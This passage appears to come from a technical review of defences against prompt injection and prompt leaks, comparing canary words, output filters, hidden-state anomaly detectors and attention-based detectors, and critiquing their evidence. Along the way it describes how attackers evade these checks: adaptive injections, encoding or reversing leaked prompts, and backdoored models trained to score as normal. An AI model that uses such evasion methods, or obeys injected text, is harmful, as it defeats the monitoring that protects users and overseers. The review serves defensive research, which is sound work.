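| Hate-speech detection | 82% | 0% | 10.0% | 98.7% |
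| Grammar correction | 81% | 0% | 4.5% | 97.5% |
| Spam detection | 79% | 1% | 4.8% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment analysis | 85% | 0% | 10.5% | 93.7% |
| Duplicate sentences | 100% | 0% | 11.7% | 88.2% |
| Logical inference | 97% | 0% | 8.5% | 87.3% |
| Summarising | 92% | 0% | 7.0% | 46.5% |

Choudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning made the detector worse against their attack. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the untuned model hardly ever returned the key, even for clean texts, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks. The table shows that DataSentinel, the only usable detector of the two, fails badly against this attack, but it does not show how far fine-tuning raised $e_2$.

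Liu and colleagues had tried an attack with a similar conditional structure, and DataSentinel caught every instance. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their own version, and most instances evaded detection. Training DataSentinel on that version too would probably stop that wording, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in almost endless ways. Keeping the test's wording secret would not help much either, because the injected text only has to distinguish the test from the assistant's real task.

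Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tried in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences under adaptive attack. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injected text that would turn a sentiment-analysis request into spam detection, or the reverse. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Their example injection redefines the assigned task so that the attacker's task looks like part of it, and doesn't mention the key.

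### Canary words

A canary word is a random string that the defender hides in the system prompt. If it appears in a reply, the model has probably leaked the prompt. False alarms should be very rare, because an ordinary reply would not contain a long random string by chance. The known-answer test instead raises an alarm when its string is missing.

Canary words are meant to detect prompt leaks, in which an attacker gets the model to reveal its instructions. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the canary checks in two open-source detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Vigil generates a new 16-character string for each session, and Rebuff uses 8 characters by default. Both wrap the string in special characters and put it at the start of the system prompt.

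Gakh and Bahsi built an application on GPT-3.5 that answered questions about documents. They wrote 11,000 attack prompts in 11 classes and confirmed that each one made the application reveal its instructions. Vigil's default canary check caught none, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any class, because the model repeated its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat the canary as part of its instructions, and that Vigil's special characters made the canary look like a programmer's comment. Moving Vigil's canary into the middle of the prompt made no difference.

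They then added a line to Rebuff's prompt telling the model to include the canary only if someone asked for its instructions. This raised detection to 72% on average, with a range of 41% to 94% depending on the class. Oddly, the check did worst on the plainest requests. The improved check depends on the model following the added line while breaking the defender's other rules for the attacker.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and only about 2% of the same prompts worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may also handle canaries differently. A canary can only reveal a leak that includes it. An attacker who asks for one password from the system prompt can get it without the canary, and an injection that makes an email assistant send out bank statements doesn't need to reveal the system prompt.

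### Output filters

A defender can search the model's replies for the protected text itself, instead of relying on the model to copy a marker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter as one of nine configurations. The system prompt contained a login token, a database access ID, an escalation code, some ordinary instructions and the bot's name. An attacking model wrote ten prompts per round, scored the replies for leaks, and used the best prompts to write the next ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the target, with its safety filters off.

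One configuration had no defence. Five others used a single defence other than the output filter, and all five eventually leaked nearly everything:

- Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a language model failed after 39 rounds.
- Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets failed after 49 rounds.
- Marking the user's input as data failed after 84 rounds.
- Ranking the system prompt above the user's input failed after 247 rounds.
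- Putting the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt failed after 277 rounds.

The output filter let through no leaks in 500 rounds, either alone or combined with all the other defences. When Deep and colleagues removed it from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never one of the three secrets. They report no leaks in any of six further runs, which they count as 15,000 attacks. Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so their total may cover only one of the two configurations.

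The paper's list of defences describes a filter that blocks any reply containing a substring of the system prompt. Elsewhere, the paper describes the filter as a comparison with known secret values, which would be a narrower check. It gives neither a minimum length for a matching substring nor a false positive rate. A filter that matches short phrases from the prompt could block many harmless replies, while one that matches only a long random token would block almost none.

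The score of zero is limited evidence of protection because the filter and the scoring look for nearly the same thing. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained a secret, the bot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. If the model spelled out the token letter by letter, encoded it in Base64 or described it in other words, the reply could pass the filter and still score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It also affected the search for attacks, since the attacking model used the same scores to choose which prompts to develop further, and encoded leaks did not raise those scores. The experiment therefore shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but not how well it would stop an attacker who aims for encoded ones.

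Gakh and Bahsi describe an earlier attack of this kind, PLeak, which has the model reverse the order of the words in its instructions or add a prefix to each sentence, so that the attacker can restore the original afterwards. A filter could decode Base64 and a few other common formats before searching, but it could not cover every transformation a capable model can carry out. Some leaks contain no secret to match. Deep and colleagues saw their attacker learn about secrets from how the model's refusals changed with the question.

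Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing, and the paper recommends its product. The central claim about exact matching doesn't depend on trusting the company, though, because a fixed comparison in separate software gives the same answer however persuasive the attacker's prompt was. The experiment covered only single messages typed by a user, so it is not direct evidence about instructions hidden in emails or documents.

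An exact filter suits a secret that the defender can list in advance and that should never appear in any output, such as a database password. The software still has to check every route by which data can leave. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot sent data out by three routes, and a filter on the visible reply would not necessarily cover any of them. Keeping the password out of the context and letting separate software use it is safer, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

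The email assistant's bank statements are harder to protect with a filter that searches for known secrets. The worker may want to see the account balance in a summary, but the same number in a message to a stranger is a leak. To distinguish the two, the defender would have to check the recipient in the tool call itself. The filter would also miss an injection that puts the attacker's account number into a reply to the supplier, because that number isn't on the list of secrets.

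## Hidden states that depart from clean traffic

A defender with white-box access can compare the model's hidden states with those from a clean reference set. This requires neither examples of attacks nor a list of strings to look for, whereas an output filter catches only strings that the defender listed in advance.

### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano described the most ambitious version of this idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs may not reveal it.

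In the main example, a model predicts what security cameras will film in a vault that holds a diamond. On every trusted input, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is still there. On a new input, it may predict the same picture because a thief will swap in a fake. The computation behind the prediction is then different, so a detector that could check whether the usual computation produced it would notice the theft.

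More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, with mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over a trusted dataset. Some set of mechanisms explains why $f$ varies across that dataset. For a new input $x^*$, the detector estimates how much of $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from those mechanisms and how much comes from new ones. How unusual the input looks doesn't determine this split, because the model can process a strange input with the usual mechanisms or an ordinary-looking one with new mechanisms.

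A detector for an email assistant needs to distinguish unusual content from an unusual reason for acting. An invoice in a language the office has never dealt with is unusual, but the assistant summarises it for the normal reason. When the assistant searches for bank statements, however, it may be acting on an attacker's paragraph rather than the worker's request. Even a detector that made this distinction perfectly would miss a fraudster's word-for-word copy of a supplier's bank notice, as text screens do, because the copy produces the same hidden states as the original.

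The ideal detector would need an explanation of the model's behaviour that software could check against each new input. In 2022, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation. Experimenters have mostly used statistics on hidden states instead. ARC also suggested testing detectors on backdoored models, which are trained to behave differently when a trigger appears in the input. Such a model has two known mechanisms, so it is easy to check whether a detector can tell them apart.

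### Models that answer in two ways

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a similar test with what it calls quirky models. It fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when the prompt named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone doesn't always show which mode the model is in. Detectors trained only on Alice's examples reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have told the two modes apart from the name alone.

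*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The clean reference set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to tolerate harder questions and unfamiliar names, and flag only the faulty rule.

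Most of the detectors measured how far a hidden state lay from the clean ones. A standard way to do this is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a hidden state $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the clean hidden states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. With a single coordinate, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, a deviation counts for more in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary.

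Using this distance, Johnston and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B (0.87 in EleutherAI's earlier write-up) and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best of their other clean-only detectors reached 0.85 and 0.76. Results varied widely between tasks. For each task, the table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors they tried and whether Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

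| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn both modes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Logical inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

Llama never learned both modes on three of these tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. It did learn both on city populations and sentiment, but detection stayed close to chance. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so every test example looked unusual for a harmless reason. A company would have the same problem if it calibrated a detector on a quiet month and the type of email then changed.

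Most of the clean-only detectors did slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer than when they would disagree. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.83 when they would agree and 0.79 when they would disagree. This is what Christiano hoped for, a detector that can flag the reason for an output even when the output looks fine. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a detector that only picked up which group a name belonged to would produce the same result.

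Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that used the unlabelled test examples to find directions in which those examples varied more than the clean ones. This raised the average AUROC to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. All the anomalies in each task came from one faulty rule, which probably helped. EleutherAI notes that the advantage may disappear if each anomaly is of a new type. Rare injections would also barely affect the variation across a batch of emails.

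### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a detector designed for deployed models. LCF measures how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Min, Pham and Sun argue that the hidden state changes in small, fairly regular steps on ordinary text, while an attack redirects the model's processing and causes an abnormal jump between some layers. LCF needs 200 clean examples and does not change the model's weights.

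The software takes its measurements while the model reads the prompt, before it writes anything. At each layer $\ell$ it records the hidden state $h_\ell$ of the last prompt token, and then does the following:

1. It subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$.
2. It standardises each coordinate of the difference by its clean mean $\mu_\ell$ and clean standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, and takes the length of the resulting vector as the layer's score, $s_\ell = \lVert (\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell \rVert_2$.
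3. It rescales the layer's score by the mean $\bar{s}_\ell$ and standard deviation $\hat{\sigma}_\ell$ of that score on clean examples, $z_\ell = (s_\ell - \bar{s}_\ell)/\hat{\sigma}_\ell$.
4. It combines the layers into one number with the Mahalanobis distance, $D = \sqrt{(z-\bar{z})^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (z-\bar{z})}$, where $\hat{\Sigma}$ is an estimate of how the layers' scores vary together on clean text.
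5. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed safe message.

Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. After standardisation, each coordinate has a mean square of about 1 on clean text, so a typical clean layer score is around $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. If the clean scores at some layer have a standard deviation of 5, an email that scores 79 there gets $z_\ell = 3$.

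The second step ignores correlations between coordinates because 200 examples are far too few to estimate a full 4,096 by 4,096 covariance matrix. The covariance matrix between layers is only 32 by 32 for Llama, but the estimate is still noisy. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance matrix with a simple one that has equal variances and no correlations. The data determine the proportions.

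To set the threshold, LCF scores each clean example with a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199. Without this leave-one-out step, each example would influence the matrix used to score it and so look too normal. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, for a target false positive rate of 10%.

### Two layers with a correlation of 0.8

Min and colleagues argue that the combined distance detects a disturbance spread over many correlated layers, even if no single layer stands out. A small calculation shows that whether it does depends on the pattern of the disturbance.

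Take two layers whose clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. If a new input deviates by $a$ at one layer and $b$ at the other, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If both layers score two standard deviations above their means, then $D = \sqrt{1.6/0.36} \approx 2.1$, hardly more than the 2 that either layer would give alone. If one layer scores two standard deviations above its mean and the other scores two below, then $D = \sqrt{14.4/0.36} \approx 6.3$. If the layers were independent, both cases would give $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$.

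Clean inputs often raise both layers together, so a joint rise counts as one piece of evidence in the distance. The distance increases much more when the layers move apart, which rarely happens on clean inputs. This difference grows with the number of layers. If 32 layers all have pairwise correlations of 0.8 and all rise by two standard deviations, the distance is only 2.2, while 32 independent layers would give 11.3. In an example from Min and colleagues, Llama's threshold for emails was 5.15.

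The effect of a disturbance spread across layers accumulates only if the layers are weakly correlated or the disturbance breaks the usual pattern of correlation between them. Shrinkage loosens this condition somewhat by reducing the estimated correlations.

Some of their own results fit this. They compared LCF on backdoored models with a simpler detector that reads only the third-from-last layer. For one backdoor in Llama, LCF missed 30% of triggered inputs, while the single-layer detector missed 0.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer detector missed 14.2% on average, compared with 0.9% for LCF, because the disturbance often appeared in other layers. The main benefit of combining layers is that the defender doesn't have to guess which one to read.

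### LCF on injected emails and code questions

Min and colleagues tested LCF on injections using two of BIPIA's tasks, an email assistant and questions about code. For each task, they took 100 clean samples and made two injected versions of each, one with a text instruction to do a different task, such as answering in a cipher, and one with malicious code. They calibrated on 80 clean samples at a time, fewer than the 200 they used elsewhere, and tested on the other 20.

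LCF flagged every text injection on all four models in both tasks, and every code injection in the emails. It did less well on malicious code inside questions about code.

| Model | Clean emails flagged | Clean code questions flagged | Code injections flagged in code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 13% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 19% | 100% |

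The perfect results on text come from conspicuous attacks. In the printed examples, a label in square brackets marks an instruction for the assistant. One such email scored 19.0 on Llama, while its clean version scored 3.5. Min and colleagues checked that the added length did not explain the difference, and found that longer injections raised the score less. But they did not insert harmless text with the same kind of label, so the label itself may account for part of the increase.

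This kind of control can greatly change how well a detector appears to work. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows this for classifiers trained on labelled attacks. On the standard test, position in the conversation and text length gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any hidden states. The standard classifiers also flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding such texts to the training data as clean examples cut this to between 3% and 16%. A detector trained only on clean data could use the same remedy, because these harmless texts are clean examples too.

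LCF reads the hidden state of the last prompt token, as PIShield does. Gupta and Tembey found that PIShield detected resisted injections better than obeyed ones, so LCF may have the same weakness. Min and colleagues counted every injected prompt as an attack, whether or not the model would have obeyed it.

The false positive rate is a more immediate obstacle. LCF flagged 13% to 19% of clean inputs against a target of 10%, so an assistant would refuse about one ordinary email in seven. If one email in 10,000 carries an injection, there would be roughly 1,500 false alarms for each real attack. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, and the large gap between 3.5 and 19.0 suggests it would still catch blatant injections.

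Min and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the small number of clean examples. Chance alone should have put some of the eight rates below 10%, though, and none was. The leave-one-out step may be partly responsible. As they describe it, LCF refits only the covariance between layers, so each example still contributes to the coordinate means and spreads that standardise its own hidden states. That would make the clean scores, and so the threshold, slightly too low. (How to set thresholds with a guaranteed false positive rate is a separate topic.)

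The clean examples also have to match the kind of input the deployed system receives. Calibration on a generic set of 200 instructions did not transfer to emails or code questions, so Min and colleagues had to calibrate separately for each. LCF needs separate thresholds for different kinds of input, although it can use the same procedure for every kind of attack. An assistant that reads email, web pages and spreadsheets would probably need a clean set for each.

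They also report that different attacks disturb different layers, with jailbreaks affecting early layers, injections middle layers and backdoors late layers. They call this evidence preliminary, and their figures don't fit the pattern very well, since text injections in code questions caused the largest changes in late layers on three of the four models.

### An attacker who trains against the score

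LCF's adaptive test covered only backdoors. The attacker trains the model and knows the whole detector, so Min and colleagues added to the training objective a penalty of $\lambda$ times the LCF score on triggered inputs. A larger $\lambda$ trains the model more strongly to make triggered inputs look normal. The table shows how often three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3-8B succeeded without being detected.

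| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | BadNet (a trigger word) | Sleeper (a phrase at the start) | VPI (an instruction at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4% | 76.5% |

The single-layer detector did far worse. At $\lambda = 2$, the three backdoors evaded it 97%, 98.5% and 35% of the time. Monitoring every layer makes evasion harder, although the jump from 0% to 76.5% for the last backdoor shows that protection can fail suddenly. Min and colleagues suggest that the other two had reached a ceiling, beyond which the backdoor would stop working, but this is uncertain because they tested nothing above $\lambda = 5$.

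These figures are weak evidence about prompt injection, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can change the model's weights, while one who sends an email can change only the text. However, the email's sender can try thousands of wordings against a copy of an open-weight model and keep the one that the detector scores lowest. Min and colleagues leave adaptive injected text to future work, so their experiments don't show how well LCF would detect it. LCF missed 57% of code injections on Llama, though these had not been tuned to evade it and only resembled the surrounding code.

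### Sparse features

Hidden states are hard to compare partly because each coordinate mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. A hidden state with 4,096 coordinates might become 16,384 features, with about 100 nonzero at a time.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used such features to detect unsafe content from clean examples alone. Their simpler method sorts the clean examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are most often active. It scores a new input by how much its values for these features differ from those at the centre of the nearest cluster. The clean set had about 206,000 examples per model.

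On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the method had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 for harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. The evaluation did not include injections. A classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99. The gap was wider at a usable threshold, with 5% of safe inputs flagged, where the clean-only method caught 26% to 68% of unsafe inputs and the trained classifier caught 91% to 96%. The method also reads the last token of the model's response, so an agent would have to wait for the check before acting.

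The sparse features seem to add little. Averaged over the five models, the plain Mahalanobis distance on hidden states scored 0.89 and the sparse method 0.90. Johnston and colleagues found the same on Llama, where plain hidden states and the best detector on sparse features both scored 0.74. Scores from the two kinds of detector correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they were mostly drawing the same distinctions.

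A harder test added two kinds of harmless text absent from the clean set. The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 on the six models tested. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC above 0.96 by adjusting the score within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This adjustment requires labelled examples, and a defender who has never seen an injection has no unsafe ones.

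They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a detector fitted to enough clean examples comes close to the best possible description of clean inputs. The theorem does not cover whether unsafe inputs fall outside that description. More clean data can make the description more precise, but it does not show which departures from it are dangerous.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also used sparse features to monitor injected agent runs, but with a classifier trained on labelled attacks. The agent did not complete the attacker's goal in any of the paper's attack examples, so the results concern the less dangerous cases.

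### Other detectors built on clean inputs

Two further detectors target jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) keeps a bank of harmless prompts and tracks which of them are nearest to a new prompt at each layer. A jailbreak's nearest neighbours tend to change in an unusual way from layer to layer. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a small network to compress and rebuild the model's internal representations of safe inputs, and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of attack. Both could in principle run on emails, but a jailbreak is meant to get past the model's safety training, while an injected request to forward a document may be harmless in itself.

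A defender can also use a distance score to back up a trained classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers on a restricted set of unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the set left out, such as jailbreaks and lying about tool calls. The classifier alone caught 39% of these failures on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

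Feng and colleagues also included harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure false alarms on text that is merely unusual. When such cases turn up, they suggest adding them to the clean data. This should work for a new language or a new type of invoice, although someone has to check that each flagged input is harmless.

### Activation geometry

Instead of comparing an input with clean traffic, a defender can measure how the model's hidden state responds to a question about it. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, put the same question $Q$ in front of every input $p$, for example whether the prompt is malicious. They then took the change in the last token's hidden state at the final layer,

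$$\Delta^Q(p) = m(Q \,\|\, p) - m(p)$$

where $m$ is that hidden state. No person labels anything. The labels come from the model itself, according to whether it gives "yes" or "no" a higher probability as the answer to the question.

On about 1,800 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text, the best features of this kind predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.60 on Llama and 0.66 on Gemma. The hidden state without the question gave 0.56 and 0.62. These results are weak, and they measure agreement with the model's verdict rather than with the correct answer. Llama's verdict differed from the dataset's label on 951 prompts and Gemma's on 979, more than half in each case. Qwen-2.5-32B classified only 15 of the 1,800 prompts as malicious.

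These models are fairly small and the question was blunt, so a stronger model might give much better verdicts. But then the defender could simply read the model's answer, as with a prompted judge. LeVi and colleagues had more success using the geometry to choose which dataset to add when training an ordinary injection classifier. Their best combination of measures picked the most useful of six datasets in 18 of 19 comparisons, although they chose that combination using the same 19 comparisons.

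## Attention and other signs that injected text is steering the answer

An anomaly score built on clean traffic responds to anything unusual in an input, including an invoice in a new language. A more specific sign of a successful injection is that the model bases its answer on the attacker's text and neglects the user's request. A defender with white-box access can look for this in the attention weights.

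### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured attention from the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer there. On clean inputs, certain attention heads gave much of their attention to the instruction. When the data contained an injection, the same heads shifted attention towards the injected text, a change the paper calls the distraction effect. On Llama-3-8B, the kinds of attack that succeeded more often also caused a larger shift.

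For each head $h$, the focus score is

$$F_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

where $A_h(I)$ is the total attention from the last token to the instruction and $A_h(D)$ is the total to the data. For the email assistant, $I$ is the worker's request and $D$ is whatever the mailbox tool returned. The paper itself defines the score as $A_h(I)$ alone, but the public code uses the ratio, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out.

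Most heads do not show the effect, so the defender first has to find those that do. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences to serve as clean data, and the instruction asks the model to say some random word. The software makes 30 synthetic injections by adding a stock override phrase to each sentence, with a request to say a different word. It then calculates each head's mean focus score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on both groups, and keeps the head if

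$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{attack}} > k\,(\sigma_{\text{clean}} + \sigma_{\text{attack}})$$

with $k = 4$ by default. To check a new input, the software averages the focus scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't change the model's weights or use real attacks. It still needs the 30 clean sentences and 30 synthetic injections to select which attention heads to monitor.

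Suppose a model had only three heads, with these invented scores:

| Head | Clean mean (s.d.) | Attack mean (s.d.) | Drop under attack | Drop needed at $k = 4$ | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.40 | 0.32 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.35 | 0.28 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.60 (0.04) | −0.30 | 0.28 | No |

The detector averages the scores of heads A and B. On Monday's clean inbox they score 0.78 and 0.68, averaging 0.73. On Tuesday, with the hidden paragraph in the invoice, they score 0.45 and 0.33, averaging 0.39. A threshold of 0.6 passes Monday's inbox and flags Tuesday's. Head C separates the two groups equally well, but its attention to the instruction rises under attack, so the rule excludes it.

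The rule keeps only about 0.3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly three. These gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a public collection of short normal and injected prompts, compared with 0.821 when averaging all the heads. Raising $k$ to 5 left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

Attention Tracker's AUROC on deepset was 0.97 to 0.99 across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, while a known-answer test on the same models reached only 0.45 to 0.70. Attention Tracker also needs no extra run of the model, because the model computes these attention weights anyway.

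### Long tool results

Kawasaki and Lee repeated the test in October 2026 on the same five models and added three collections of indirect attacks. They first fixed a bug in the public code that misplaced the boundary between instruction and data by a token. They also built an alternative, AttnDA, which learns a weight for every head from labelled examples. Leaving out a small correction for stability, the weight is

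$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attack}}}$$

and the detector adds up $w_h F_h$ over all heads. In the three-head example, head A gets a weight of about −118 and head C a weight of 120, so AttnDA relies on both about equally.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. In the last two columns, the detector learned from labelled examples of the same collection.

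| Test inputs | Attention Tracker, synthetic injections | Attention Tracker, labelled examples | AttnDA, labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked on short prompts, as originally reported, but was close to guessing on AgentDojo. Choosing its heads using AgentDojo data hardly helped. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads in the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, focused more, not less, on the original instruction during an attack, as head C does. Attention Tracker has to ignore such heads, while AttnDA can use them. It is unclear why they behave this way, and about a quarter of the model's heads did not consistently shift their focus in either direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the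 data.

Length may be part of the problem. Suppose a head gives each of 20 instruction tokens 100 times as much attention as each data token. With 500 data tokens, its focus score is $2{,}000/2{,}500 = 0.8$. With 5,000, the score falls to $2{,}000/7{,}000 \approx 0.29$, even without an attack. Hung and colleagues concluded that length hardly matters after testing varied data with a single instruction. But Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PIShield* that Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of clean inputs on two collections of long documents and none on four collections of short ones.

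However, length alone cannot explain the AUROC of 0.57 on AgentDojo, which means that the scores ranked attacks below clean inputs only slightly more often than chance. If long tool results lowered every score by the same amount, the threshold would be wrong, but attacks would still rank below clean inputs.

The AgentDojo figures rest on only 51 samples, 25 from a banking assistant and 26 from a workplace chat assistant, because Kawasaki and Lee ran short of GPU memory. Attention Tracker's AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 across the five models. AttnDA's 0.94 has a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.00, so its advantage over Attention Tracker looks real, though its size is uncertain. That advantage nearly disappears when AttnDA is trained on the synthetic injections or any of the other collections, after which it reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. A defender would therefore need labelled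 attacks from the setting they want to protect, which a label-free detector is supposed to work without.

Memory is a practical obstacle too. Fast attention software never stores the full table of attention weights, but Attention Tracker's code makes the model keep a table for every head, with one entry for each pair of tokens. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. The tables grow with the square of the input length, so ten times the length would need about a hundred times the extra memory. The detector uses only the last row of each table, so storing only that row would avoid most of the extra memory, but Kawasaki and Lee left this for later work.

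### Obeyed and resisted attacks

Attention Tracker did much better in the other October 2026 test, Gupta and Tembey's comparison of five internal signals, at least on attacks that worked. Its AUROC was 0.949 on Qwen3.6 and 0.887 on Gemma 4 for injections the models obeyed, but only 0.691 and 0.636 for those they resisted. PIShield was better at detecting injections the models resisted than those they obeyed.

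PIShield's training helps explain this. Zou and colleagues collected 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 into which they had inserted instructions. They passed each text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and trained a linear classifier on each layer. The detector uses the layer whose classifier was most accurate on held-out examples. In their own tests, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average, and a check took about 0.03 seconds.

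In this original form, PIShield does not take the user's request as input. It learns to detect whether a text contains an instruction, regardless of how the model responds to it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions. An overt command to ignore the user gives such a classifier a strong signal, but current models often do not follow it. Attention Tracker measures which text the model attends to as it starts its answer, and a model has to attend to injected text to follow it.

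Attention is still only a sign of influence. An assistant has to read an email closely to summarise it, and a head can attend to a sentence without changing the answer much. (Removing the text and running the model again measures influence more directly, but costs an extra run.)

A study by Qin and colleagues, which Gupta and Tembey cite, supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether the model will obey it. Across six models, a classifier trained to detect injections reached an AUROC of 1.000. The same classifier's score predicted which injections the model would obey with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for a classifier trained on obedience. Because 0.707 is above chance, obeyed attacks tended to score higher than failed ones, unlike with PIShield. Presence detectors therefore don't always work best on failed attacks, and whether they do may depend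 on which attacks the test includes.

Gupta and Tembey's choice of attacks could have affected their results. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks were reworked versions of failed ones, all with an added line telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as authoritative. A detector might have responded to that line. But on Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were reworked, and the gap between obeyed and resisted attacks was about the same size, so the added line is unlikely to be the main cause.

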